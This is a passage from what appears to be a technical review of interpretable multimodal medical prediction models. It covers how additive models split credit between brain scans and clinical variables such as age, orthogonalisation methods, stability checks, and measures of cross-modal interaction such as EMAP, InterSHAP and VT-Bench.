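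The disadvantage is that the model can use only what somebody chose to measure, so a sign that nobody has described yet can't contribute to the prediction. Measurements also depend on the scanner and the software, and a badly drawn outline produces a wrong volume that looks as precise as a correct one.

Radiomics is meant to capture more of the image by computing hundreds of measures of brightness, shape and texture inside an outlined region. With so many candidates, researchers often use LASSO, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets most of them to zero. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Characterization and Outcome Prediction*, a review of prostate cancer studies, presents logistic regression with LASSO as an interpretable alternative to deep learning because it reveals which radiomic and clinical predictors the model selected. LASSO does reveal this, but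 a selected texture statistic is much harder to interpret than a volume. Its contribution to the prediction is known exactly, but hardly any doctor could look at the scan and tell whether its value is right.

*Grayscale ultrasound radiomics for characterizing subpleural pulmonary lesions* compares such a model with the consensus of six radiologists on lesions at the edge of the lung. The model had an AUC of 0.865, and the study concludes that it performs as well as experts because the difference in errors wasn't significant. But of 331 cases, the model got 81 wrong (75.5% correct) and the radiologists 67 (79.8% correct). The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from about 1 point in the model's favour to 9 points in the radiologists'.

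### What each design lets a reader inspect

The costs in this table come from different diseases, measures and comparators, so they can't rank the designs.

| Image term | What can be inspected | What stays hidden | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | The size of the scan's contribution | Everything behind it | The baseline for the other designs |
| Prototypes (PANIC) | Similarity to each stored scan | Which voxels produced the similarity | None shown: 60.7% against 56.2% for one fusion model, with overlapping spreads |
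| Prototypes (PIMPNet) | Points for each image and age prototype | The same, with 74 prototypes in a typical scan | Not measured against a black box; adding age left accuracy at 83% |
| Concept bottleneck | The contribution of each named finding, if the second stage is a sum | Leaked information, and how the network recognised the finding | Polyps: +0.23 points of F1 (−2.62 to 3.08) against a matched black box |
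| MultiFIX | The formula that combines the features | What an image feature represents | 0.837 against 0.838 for the network it replaced, on a constructed outcome |
| Measured features | A curve for each measurement | Anything nobody measured | Not measured against an image network; lung ultrasound: 75.5% correct against 79.8% for radiologists |

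## Keeping contributions from shifting between inputs

The contributions in an additive model always sum to the predicted log-odds, but the same sum can be divided among the inputs in different ways. If a brain scan reveals a patient's age, the model can include the effect of age in the age term, in the image term or partly in both without changing the predictions.

### Two models with identical predictions

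Suppose an image network can read standardised age z (the number of standard deviations above the mean) off a brain scan, along with other information u that is unrelated to age. Two models could then look like this:

| | Age term | Image term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8z | 0.4z + u | 1.2z + u |
| Model B | 0.3z | 0.9z + u | 1.2z + u |

For a patient with z = 1.5 and u = 0.2, age contributes 1.2 and the scan 0.8 in Model A, compared with 0.45 and 1.55 in Model B. Both totals are 2.0. Age multiplies this patient's odds by 3.3 in Model A and by 1.6 in Model B, yet the two models have the same AUC, log-loss and calibration on any test set. A model with −0.5z for age and 1.7z + u for the scan would predict just as well, but old age would appear protective.

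Concurvity means that a combination of the other terms can reproduce all or part of one term. Scans usually reveal age only roughly, so with unlimited data a single split between the image and age terms would fit best, but with limited data that split can be hard to find. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that the squared error in the image term is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the squared error in the predictions, excluding irreducible noise. Here ρ is the highest correlation that any function of the scan can have with any function of the clinical variables. The factor is 1.3 for ρ = 0.5, 5.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 50 for ρ = 0.99, so a model can predict well and still have badly wrong contributions. A large network can also memorise the ages of its training patients, which leaves the split undetermined in the training data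 even if scans and age are unrelated.

There are also two legitimate ways to split a prediction between the scan and the clinical data, and it isn't obvious which to aim for. Suppose brain shrinkage raises the risk of dementia and older people have more of it. The direct effect of the scan counts all of a patient's shrinkage, while Pfeuffer and colleagues' residual effect counts only the shrinkage beyond what is usual for someone with the same clinical values and assigns the rest to age. When age can be determined exactly from the scan, as in the example, only the residual effect can be estimated. It gives this patient 1.8 for age and 0.2 for the scan.

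A builder can control the split as follows:

1. Fit a regression to the clinical variables alone and start the joint training from its coefficients.
2. Centre every term, then measure how well the clinical variables predict the image term.
3. Move the shared part to the clinical terms by orthogonalisation after training. A penalty during training is a weaker alternative.
4. Refit the model with new random seeds and on resampled patients, and check that the contributions hold still.
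5. Report the rule that decided the split alongside the contributions.

### How the order of training decides the split

If the age coefficient and the network's weight on z both start at zero, their gradients are the same at every step. With equal learning rates, each ends up contributing 0.6z. If the age coefficient learns three times as fast, age contributes 0.9z and the scan contributes 0.3z. The split then reflects the choice of learning rates rather than anything medical. In a real image network, the architecture and starting weights also affect how quickly the network learns to detect age.

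The same patient would get these contributions:

| Order of training | Age | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Both together from zero, equal learning rates | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Image network first, then a regression on its score and age | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Clinical regression first, then both together | 1.8 | 0.2 |

An image network trained alone uses all the predictive information in the image, so its score is already 1.2z + u and age adds nothing to the later regression. When training starts from a clinical regression instead, the age coefficient is already about 1.2, which leaves only u for the network to learn. The Zurich stroke group trained its models this way, and the clinical coefficients hardly changed when the scan was added. This is weak evidence that the scans and clinical data share little information, because the coefficients would probably have hardly changed however much the scans revealed about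 age.

Freezing the clinical coefficients completely is riskier because it prevents them from changing when the scan is added. For example, the age coefficient should shrink if the scan measures the relevant damage better than age does.

Training the image network first can also make the predictions worse. Suppose the true log-odds are z + u, where z is the patient's age and u is a signal the scan shows clearly. The scan shows age only as z + e, where the error e has the same variance as z. The best score from the scan alone is then u + 0.5(z + e). A second-stage regression can add the patient's recorded age, but it can only scale the score as a whole. If u has half the standard deviation of z, the best multiplier by least squares is 0.5, which halves the contribution of u in order to reduce the error from e.

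Pfeuffer and colleagues avoid this by replacing the weights in the image network's score, which is a weighted sum of the features in its last layer. They estimate the new weights together with the coefficients of the clinical variables, using a ridge penalty (on the squared weights) and patients who were not used to train the network. In the example, the feature z + e can now get a weight of zero while u keeps its full weight.

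The researchers tested the method by predicting high alcohol consumption from brain MRI scans in the UK Biobank. They resampled the training data so that age was strongly linked to the outcome, and the test data so that it was not. The AUC of an ordinary image network fell from about 0.70 to 0.62 because it had learned to rely on age. Refitting the last layer with age as a variable recovered most of the loss, but only when the refit used different patients from those used to train the network. Training a network jointly with age as an extra input did not separate the effect of age from that of the image. Because the researchers deliberately created a strong link with age, the gain in an ordinary hospital dataset would probably be smaller.

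### Centring the terms and measuring concurvity

The image term needs centring as much as the clinical terms do, but centring only stops arbitrary constants from moving between terms. For this reason, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) treat constant shifts and concurvity as separate problems in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. Models A and B are already centred, since z and u average zero.

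*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) measures concurvity by computing every term's output for every patient and averaging the absolute correlations over all pairs of terms. If u has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between the age and image terms is 0.62 in Model A and 0.87 in Model B. The correlation would be zero if the terms were 1.2z and u.

Averaging the correlation over all pairs of terms can hide redundancy in a model with many clinical variables. If a model has ten uncorrelated clinical terms with equal variance and an image term that is exactly their sum, the image term is completely redundant. But its correlation with each clinical term is only 0.32, and the average over all 55 pairs is 0.06. A better measure for a model with a scan is the R² from regressing the image term on all the clinical variables, which is the share of the image term's variance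 that they explain. The R² is 1 in this example, 0.39 for Model A and 0.76 for Model B.

### Penalising correlated terms

Siems and colleagues also use their measure as a penalty:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Corr}(f_i, f_j)\big|$$

where p is the number of terms. It works with any additive model trained by gradient descent, so an image term can be one of the f's. They switch it on after the first 5% of training steps, for stability. Each training step estimates the correlations from one batch, so larger batches make the penalty more accurate. To choose λ, they plot prediction error against concurvity for a range of values and look for the point beyond which the error starts to climb.

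On California house prices, the penalty cut average concurvity from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the validation error from 0.59 to 0.66. Siems and colleagues describe this as maintaining high accuracy, but a 12% increase in error matters. They report a milder trade-off at small and moderate λ across their six datasets, three of which come from hospitals. In the housing data, the number of households and the population had large contributions that mostly cancelled each other. The penalty made both contributions small, so the model is much easier to read.

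However, the penalty doesn't guarantee a medically sensible split. Siems and colleagues gave an additive network two identical inputs, and with the penalty it used one or the other depending on the random starting weights. When the inputs were correlated at 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the penalised network usually, but not always, used that one. In the housing data, the importance of longitude and latitude fell into two clusters over 60 seeds for the same reason. Averaging an ensemble can then undo the penalty's effect. If half the networks attribute all of 1.2z to age and half attribute it all to the scan, the average contributions are 0.6z for age and 0.6z + u for the scan, which have a correlation of 0.77.

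Zero correlation doesn't make the split unique either. If age is normally distributed, q = (z² − 1)/√2 is uncorrelated with z. An age term of 0.6z + 0.6q and an image term of 0.6z − 0.6q + u still sum to 1.2z + u, and their correlation is exactly zero. The penalty is therefore zero, but the age curve is J-shaped even though the sum is linear in z. When Zhang and colleagues trained additive networks with the penalty, the terms became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way. They suggest penalising a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships.

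### Orthogonalisation

Orthogonalisation replaces the arbitrary choice with a fixed rule. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, combine a regression with a neural network and remove from the network's features everything that a linear regression on the structured variables can predict:

$$U_\perp = \big(I - X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big)\,U$$

X has one row per patient and one column per clinical variable, plus a column of ones. U holds the image features from the network's last layer. X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀU contains each feature's fitted values from a regression on X, so (I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ)U, where I is the identity matrix, contains the residuals.

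Four patients and one feature are enough to show how the calculation works for Model B. The last patient is the one from the earlier example.

| z | Age before | Scan before | Age after | Scan after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.45 | −1.15 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.65 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.55 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

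Both z and the scan score average zero, so the column of ones has no effect. XᵀX is the sum of the squared z values, which is 5. XᵀU is the sum of z times the scan score, which is 4.5. The regression coefficient is therefore 4.5/5 = 0.9. Subtracting 0.9z from the scan scores leaves 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. Adding 0.9 to the age coefficient raises it from 0.3 to 1.2 and keeps every total the same. Starting from Model A gives the same result.

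The rule credits all shared linear information to the clinical variables. Even if the brain shrinkage visible on the scan is what actually raises the risk, the part that is typical for the patient's age still appears under age. The scan's contribution then reflects only whether the brain looks worse than expected for someone of that age.

Nonlinear overlap with the patient data stays in the image term. In the table, the remaining scan scores are exactly 0.2(z² − 1.25), so they could just be a U-shaped effect of age. Adding z² as a column of X would remove them entirely. But four patients are too few to tell whether the match is a coincidence, and each added column removes some real information by chance. Once X has as many independent columns as there are patients, nothing is left of the image term.

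Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, applied the projection to features from chest X-ray networks. For fairness, they discarded the removed part instead of adding it to clinical terms. In one set of features, the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and in another the R² for age fell from 0.529 to −0.009. The average AUC for diagnoses changed little, ranging from a 1.4% fall to a 1.8% rise. However, they checked only with linear and logistic models, and the projection is designed to prevent linear prediction, so a nonlinear model might still have recovered age or sex. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends the method to models such as logistic regression, where the step from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

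A builder also can't assume that the software orthogonalises an image. Rügamer and colleagues apply the projection only when the network receives some of the same variables as the regression. If a network receives only images, they add its output without the projection, even though an image can reveal age just as a column of ages can. *deepregression* implements the framework in R, so its users should check whether their image term has gone through the projection.

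#### Small batches

During training, the projection uses only the patients in the current batch. PANIC has 41 clinical variables, so with a batch of 32 the projected image features would be zero for every patient and the network would learn nothing. With 20 columns and 32 patients, the projection removes on average 62% of the variance of a feature unrelated to those columns. Rügamer (2023) also points out in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* that a patient's prediction then depends on who else is in the batch. Switching the projection off when making predictions removes this dependence.

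*Metadata Normalization* (2021), which puts a regression layer inside the network to remove the effects of variables such as age from intermediate features, has a similar weakness. When *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) tested this layer on synthetic images, it performed much worse with a batch of 200 than with larger batches. A version that used a penalty instead gave consistent results at every batch size tested.

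#### Orthogonalising after training

Rügamer's later method leaves training alone and changes only the finished model:

1. Train the clinical terms and the image network together, without a projection.
2. Regress the image term on the clinical variables over all training patients, and call the coefficients α.
3. Add α to the clinical coefficients and subtract xᵀα from each patient's image contribution.

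The adjustment doesn't change any predictions. The regression doesn't need all the data in memory, because XᵀX and Xᵀ times the image term can be summed over batches to give the exact answer. For a new patient, the software uses the stored α. Weber and colleagues instead compute a new projection from the test patients. This can't work in a clinic, because a projection computed from one patient at a time would set every image feature to zero.

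The same method works for curves. The builder fits the image term with a smooth curve for each clinical variable, then subtracts those curves from the image term and adds them to the shape functions. This also handles overlap such as the U-shape above. If the original curves had a smoothness penalty, this fit needs one too, or it will remove too much from the image term.

Rügamer compared the two versions on six small tabular datasets. For aerofoil noise, projecting during training gave an error of 113, hardly better than the 119 of an additive model with no network, while orthogonalising after training gave errors between 6 and 14. On two of the other datasets, the two versions gave almost the same results. Orthogonalising after training is the better default because it is easier to use and can't harm the predictions, although none of the datasets contained images.

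Orthogonalisation after training can't repair a badly trained image network. If a network trained without the clinical variables gives the score u + 0.5(z + e), where z is age and e is the error in estimating age from the scan, removing z leaves u + 0.5e. This score no longer correlates with age but still contains the error. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove this in general. In the UK Biobank test, orthogonalisation after training recovered only a small part of the lost AUC.

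### Checking that the contributions are stable

These checks are worth running before and after orthogonalisation. The examples of failure use the patient and models above.

| Check | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Refit with about 20 seeds and 20 resamples of the patients | The total stays near 2.0, but age ranges from 0.4 to 1.3 and the scan moves in the opposite direction |
| Refit without the image | The age coefficient rises from 0.3 to 1.2 |
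| Predict age and sex from the image term | Age explains 76% of the variance in the image term |

When refitting the model, the builder should compare how much each contribution varies across refits with how much the total varies. If both vary widely, the model needs more data or simpler terms. If only the contributions vary, the refits are dividing the same total differently among the inputs. When the image network and the last layer use different patients, the builder should divide the patients into groups first and then resample within each group, as Pfeuffer and colleagues did. Otherwise, copies of one patient can end up in both groups.

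Contributions can be stable and still be wrong. Starting every fit from the same clinical regression will give nearly the same split each time, and so will orthogonalisation. Fitting the terms with a different method is a more independent check. Di Cecco overlaid the curves from four ways of fitting an additive model, including boosted trees and neural networks, and the curves agreed closely. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where there is plenty of data, at least one has not finished training. With strong concurvity, however, both may have finished training and found different splits.

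Adding a strong predictor to a logistic regression also makes the other coefficients larger, even if it is independent of the other predictors. If the scan adds log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, for example, an age coefficient of 1.0 in the full model would be about 0.86 without the scan. A moderate rise in the age coefficient when the scan is added is therefore normal. A clear fall means that part of age's contribution has shifted to the scan.

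Predicting age from the image network's last-layer features tests whether the model could shift contributions between the image and age terms, while predicting age from the image term tests whether it has done so. Weber and colleagues' R² of 0.529 for predicting age from the features implies that ρ is at least about 0.73, so the squared error in the image term could be about twice the squared error in the predictions. They also regressed the network's diagnostic scores on age, sex and race. In one dataset, the log-odds for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) rose by 0.42 with every ten years of age. The network was not necessarily misusing age, since older patients may really have more effusions, but a display that labels all of that 0.42 "X-ray findings" would hide the overlap. It is best to plot the image term against age as well, because an R² from a straight line misses a U-shaped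 relationship.

### Reporting shared credit

Each label should reflect the rule used to divide shared information between the inputs. After orthogonalisation, the example patient's table could read "age, including what the scan shows of it: +1.8" and "scan, beyond what is expected at this age: +0.2". Labelling these lines just "age" and "scan" could lead readers to conclude that the scan was nearly normal, when it may show a great deal of shrinkage that is typical for the patient's age. Neither value is a causal effect.

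A paper should also give the result under the opposite rule. If everything shared is credited to the scan, the contributions change to 0 for age and 2.0 for the scan, so age's contribution ranges from 0 to 1.8. Readers also need to know the order of training, the R² of the image term on the clinical variables, and how much the contributions varied between refits.

Orthogonalising the image doesn't help when clinical variables overlap. Creatinine and urea, for example, both reflect kidney function, and their separate contributions can be unstable even when their sum is steady. It is safer to show one line for kidney function. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several models that predict almost equally well. In their simulated example, replacing one input with a closely related one raised the test error only from 0.528 to 0.539, which is within about one standard deviation. A doctor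 may have good reasons that the data can't show for preferring one of those inputs, such as a more reliable measurement.

For some patients, the two rules will lead to different conclusions about, for example, whether the scan is the main reason for concern or hardly matters. The display should then combine age and scan into one line, +2.0, because the data support only their total.

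## Measuring what is lost when inputs cannot interact

An additive model gives a scan the same contribution whatever the rest of the patient's record contains. A fusion model doesn't have this restriction. When it predicts better, interactions may explain only part of the gap, because the two models usually also differ in their image networks, pre-training and tuning. Only that part is the loss due to additivity, and a builder can estimate it by removing the interactions from the finished fusion model and scoring it again.

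### What a sum of log-odds can represent

Suppose a scan and a laboratory value can each be normal or abnormal, with equally many patients in each of the four groups. In one disease, the risk is high only when both are abnormal. In another, it is high when exactly one is abnormal. The additive columns show the additive model with the lowest log-loss for each disease.

| Scan | Laboratory value | Risk high if both: true | Additive | Risk high if exactly one: true | Additive |
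|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% | 0.8% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Abnormal | Normal | 5% | 9.2% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Normal | Abnormal | 5% | 9.2% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 60% | 55.8% | 5% | 32.5% |

The additive model predicts the first disease fairly well. Each abnormality adds 2.5 to the log-odds, which raises a risk near zero by 8 percentage points and a risk of 9% by 47 points. The AUC is 0.84, the same as for the true risks, because the high-risk group still ranks highest. The log-loss is 0.337, compared with 0.317 for the true risks, mainly because the model underestimates the risk of patients with two normal results.

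For the second disease, the additive model does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, while the true risks would give 0.81. In an additive model, the log-odds for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as the log-odds for "scan only" and "laboratory value only", because each pair uses every term once. So the first two can't both be low while the other two are both high, however flexible the terms are. This pattern requires an abnormal laboratory value to raise the risk when the scan is normal and lower it when the scan is abnormal, which is probably rare in medicine. The loss also depends on the size of the groups. If only 2% of patients had both abnormalities, an additive model could fit the other 98% well.

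Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested how often an additive model can reproduce a logical rule. Of the 16 possible yes/no rules for two yes/no inputs, an additive model fits all but two exactly, the exceptions being "exactly one input is yes" and its opposite. With three yes/no inputs from each source, they tried more than 5 million random rules, and an additive model fitted none of them perfectly. Disease doesn't follow random logical rules, so these results are weak evidence of how often medicine needs interactions, but they show that two-input examples make additive models look more capable than they are.

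### Removing the interactions from a trained model

Hessel and Lee's method, the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), takes a trained fusion model and finds the closest additive one. It scores every patient's image with every patient's clinical profile, including combinations that belong to nobody. With two patients, the log-odds might be:

| | Clinical profile 1 | Clinical profile 2 | Row mean |
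|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Column mean | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The projection replaces each output by its row mean plus its column mean minus the grand mean:

| | Clinical profile 1 | Clinical profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Image 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Changing the image now adds 2 whichever profile goes with it. In the original table it added 1 with the first profile and 3 with the second. The two real patients are on the diagonal, and their log-odds have moved from 0 to −0.5 and from 4 to 3.5. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive table has a smaller total squared difference from the original. (Their algorithm subtracts the grand mean, as here, but one equation in the paper prints a plus sign.)

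The last step is to compare the AUC and log-loss of the original and projected outputs on the real patients. If they are the same, any interactions the model learned did not help it predict. The projection must use log-odds, because a purely additive model appears to have interactions when its outputs are probabilities. A test set of 1,000 patients requires a million outputs, but if the image and clinical features meet only in the last layers, only those layers have to run a million times. For larger sets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeating the projection on random samples of about 500.

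Three things can distort the result:

- **Shared information.** Suppose the fusion model multiplies standardised age z by an estimate of z that it reads perfectly from the scan. For real patients the product is z², a U-shaped age effect that an additive model could fit. In the mismatched pairs the two factors are unrelated, so every row and column mean is zero and the projection loses the whole effect. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the task needs interactions.
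- **Interactions among clinical variables.** The projection separates the image from the clinical profile as a whole. An interaction between age and kidney function survives inside the profile's column mean.
- **Shifted probabilities.** Averaging over mismatched pairs can make the outputs too high or too low for real patients. Refitting a constant and a slope on validation patients, for the original and the projection alike, makes their log-losses comparable.

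The original results date from 2020 and concern social-media posts, so they matter now mainly as a demonstration. On seven tasks with images and text, models that allowed interactions usually beat a linear additive model. Removing the interactions made essentially no difference on six of the tasks and lowered F1 by 2.4 points on the other. In one Twitter sentiment task, accuracy was 76.1% for the linear model, 80.9% for the best interacting model and 80.7% for that model's projection, which removes its interactions. Interactions therefore accounted for only 0.2 of the 4.8 points between the linear and interacting models, so comparing those two alone would have overstated the loss from additivity.

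The method does find interactions when a model depends on them. On a set of questions about pictures, where answering requires both the question and the picture, projection cut the accuracy of the same kind of network from 70.3% to 40.5%.

### The share of a prediction that comes from interactions

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which measures how much of a model's output comes from interactions between inputs, whether or not those interactions improve accuracy. It gives a value for each patient and can be calculated without outcome data. For a model with two inputs, it compares the outputs with both inputs, with each alone and with neither, usually replacing a removed input with its average.

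Suppose these outputs are 4 with both inputs, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. Each input adds 1 by itself and combining them adds another 2, so their interaction accounts for half of the total.

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, applied the measure to brain tumours. They used data from 575 patients (508 with lower-grade glioma and 67 with glioblastoma), 195 of whom died during follow-up. Four fusion models predicted survival from microscope images of tumour tissue and the activity of 12,778 genes, with the images and the gene data each reduced to 2,048 numbers. The C-index, the survival version of the AUC, is the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by survival time.

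| How the model combines the inputs | C-index | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the features, then mixes them in hidden layers | 0.636 | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.0% |
| Multiplies image features by gene features | 0.819 | 3.7% |
| Weights the two sources differently for each patient | 0.807 | 4.5% |

Tissue images accounted for 37 to 44% of the output and genes for 52 to 60%. Even the model that multiplies the two sources was nearly additive. This is possible because a product such as (10 + x)(10 + y) is close to the sum 100 + 10x + 10y when x and y are small.

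Swift and colleagues mainly conclude that better models rely less on interactions, but they tested only four models, and the first performed poorly. Its C-index rose to 0.71 when they tuned it more carefully, so the original version was probably badly trained. The other three have almost the same accuracy, and their interaction shares show no useful pattern. It is safer to conclude that none of the four relied much on interactions, and that the better ones did not rely on them more.

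The percentages are less certain than they look. Replacing a missing input with zeros instead of its average raised the cross-attention model's share from 3% to 12%, because the network had not been trained on such inputs. The first model's share was 1.05% in cross-validation and 4.8% on the test patients. The printed formulas also leave half of the interaction in each input's own effect, so they would give 20% instead of 50% in the example above. The software probably used different formulas, because the printed ones would give about 33% for a pure "exactly one" outcome and the paper reports 99.7%. If it did use the printed ones, the true shares would be about 6 to 10%. *MSCR* (2026), a method for training models on several sources, also averages over samples before taking absolute values, which lets positive and negative interactions cancel. Shares from different papers are therefore not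 comparable.

A small share can still matter for the patients whose ranking it changes. Swift and colleagues did not measure the C-index after removing the interactions, although they could have done so with a projection.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to scans and clinical variables. Unlike age or blood pressure, gene activity describes the same tumour as the tissue image. The study also averaged the image features over the whole slide before combining them with other data, which may have removed local patterns that interact with particular genes. Neither point settles whether brain shrinkage means more at 60 than at 88. Still, the study suggests that a fusion network trained on a few hundred patients often ends up nearly additive even when its design encourages interactions.

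Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, report an interaction share of 1.3% on clinical records from the MIMIC intensive-care database. The share rose only to 2.5% with a training method that explicitly rewards information found in the combination of sources. *MSCR* also raised the share on audio and video without changing the network. A low share may therefore reflect how the model was trained as well as what the data contain.

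### Fusion models built to use interactions

Fusion designs differ in where the clinical variables can affect the reading of the image.

**Concatenation** joins the image features and clinical features into one list. If hidden layers follow, they can model interactions between the two sources. If only a weighted sum follows, the model is additive between the sources, even though papers often call it a fusion model.

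**DAFT**, the dynamic affine feature map transform, uses the clinical variables and the image to compute a multiplier and an offset for each channel of features inside the image network. For example, it could double the values of a channel that responds to brain shrinkage in a 60-year-old and halve them in an 88-year-old.

**Cross-attention** compares each part of the image with each clinical variable and mixes in the variables' features, giving more weight to those that match best. The weights depend on both sources, so the same image region can have a different effect in another patient.

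**Tabular foundation models** such as TabPFN can process the clinical data in a fusion model. *TIME* (Luo, Yuan and Xu, 2025) uses TabPFN to turn a patient's clinical variables into 192 numbers, then combines them with features from an image network. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) extends TabPFN to accept image features. On four datasets, it was more accurate than a fine-tuned TabPFN without images. That comparison shows that adding images helped, but not whether interactions between inputs contributed.

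*TIME* happens to contain a nearly clean test of cross-modal interactions. It combines the same two sets of features in four ways and always finishes with a weighted sum. Joining or adding the features keeps the model additive between the image and the tabular data, while DAFT and taking the larger of each pair let the two interact. The table compares the higher accuracy from each group, first with TabPFN handling missing clinical values and then with the median filled in.

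| Outcome | Test cases | Additive | Interacting | Additive, medians filled in | Interacting, medians filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer stage | 326 | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| COVID-19 or another disease | 164 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Type of skin lesion | 460 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 78.9% |

The winner changes in all three rows when the medians are filled in, so these differences look like noise. But the datasets are small, so a real difference of one or two points could go undetected. TabPFN also mixes the clinical variables with each other, so the test does not measure the effect of interactions among them.

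#### VT-Bench

*VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, tested dedicated fusion models on 11 prediction datasets with images and tabular data, six of them medical. The table gives accuracy for the first four outcomes and root mean squared error for the last two.

| Outcome | Samples | Best model with one source | Concatenation | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 3,287 | 0.574 (image) | 0.503 | 0.412 |
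| Skin disease | 2,298 | 0.839 (table) | 0.748 | 0.674 |
| Heart attack | 44,245 | 0.964 (image) | 0.721 | 0.699 |
| Pneumonia | 74,064 | 0.719 (image) | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| Length of stay (lower is better) | 64,048 | 14.1 (table) | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| Respiratory rate (lower is better) | 73,243 | 4.2 (image) | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Fusion beat the best single source only for pneumonia, and only slightly. Two other models in the benchmark, MMCL and CHARMS, use the clinical table for training but predict from the image alone. They scored 0.724 and 0.722 for pneumonia, so DAFT's small gain doesn't require the inputs to interact during prediction.

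Across all 11 datasets, simple concatenation had a better average rank than DAFT (5.4 against 7.7). A model that multiplies image and clinical features was unstable in regression, where its error for respiratory rate exceeded 21 million.

These results reflect poorly on current fusion designs, but they don't measure how much performance is lost through additivity, because the benchmark has no matched additive model. The single-source models also had an advantage, since some used stronger networks than the fusion models did. For heart attacks, one image network scored 0.964, while another, the kind that most fusion models use, scored 0.670 on the same images. With a gap that large, it is too early to conclude that fusion failed, and it is worth checking whether the 0.964 reflects a shortcut in the data.

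Jia, Cheng and colleagues also replaced each source's features with their average to see how much accuracy depended on them. For skin disease, averaging the photographs' features did not change the accuracy of concatenation or DAFT. Those models effectively made no use of the photographs, so interactions with them can't have helped accuracy. This check takes minutes and is worth running before attributing a result to fusion. The skin disease result also makes it less surprising that PANIC was more accurate on average than DAFT in Alzheimer's disease.

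### Designs between additive and unrestricted

#### A few named terms

The smallest step away from additivity is to add one interaction that a doctor has reason to expect. For the earlier example of a scan finding that should add 0.9 at age 50 but only 0.3 at 85, the model needs one extra coefficient (c is 1 when the finding is present and 0 otherwise):

$$0.9\,c - 0.017\,c\,(\text{age} - 50)$$

The patient's table can show the result as "scan finding, at this age: +0.6". With a continuous image score, the extra term is the score multiplied by age, both centred. For the "exactly one" disease above, a single product term would raise the AUC from 0.50 to 0.81. For the "both" disease, it would lower the log-loss from 0.337 to 0.317 but leave the AUC at 0.84.

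Those are ideal cases. Estimating an interaction takes about four times as many patients as estimating a main effect of the same size with the same precision, and real interactions are often smaller than main effects. Multiplying the image score by each of 40 clinical variables and keeping the best product will usually produce an apparent interaction by chance. Testing one or two products chosen before looking at the outcomes is safer.

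#### Separately weighted routes

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* keeps combined information in separate, labelled routes. The model uses structured hospital records, clinical notes and chest X-rays. Three routes each use one source, six use one source in the context of another, and one combines all three. There are six paired routes because interpreting the notes in the context of the X-ray is separate from interpreting the X-ray in the context of the notes. Each of the ten routes has a weight that varies by patient and outcome.

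Using 6,677 intensive-care stays, the researchers compared these models for predicting death:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Late fusion | 0.72 |
| TriMF, which combines paths for pairs of sources | 0.75 |
| MoE-Health, which selects among specialised networks | 0.77 |
| Multimodal routing | 0.80 |
| Multimodal routing, structured records only | 0.76 |

At least half of the 0.08 gap between late fusion and routing may have nothing to do with interactions. Late fusion did worse than the routing model did with structured records alone. An additive model could have matched that result by giving the notes and X-rays no weight, so the late-fusion baseline was probably poorly trained or combined its sources badly.

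The weights also don't measure how much each route contributes to the prediction. Each weight multiplies a list of 128 numbers, so a route with a large weight can have little effect on the log-odds. The route that combines all three sources received the most weight, but it can carry information that comes from only one of them. A reader can therefore see which routes the model uses, but not, for example, that the X-ray added 0.9 to the log-odds.

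#### Experts with adjustable additivity

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, give each variable several shape functions instead of one and let the rest of the patient's data choose between them:

$$o_i = \sum_k r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i)$$

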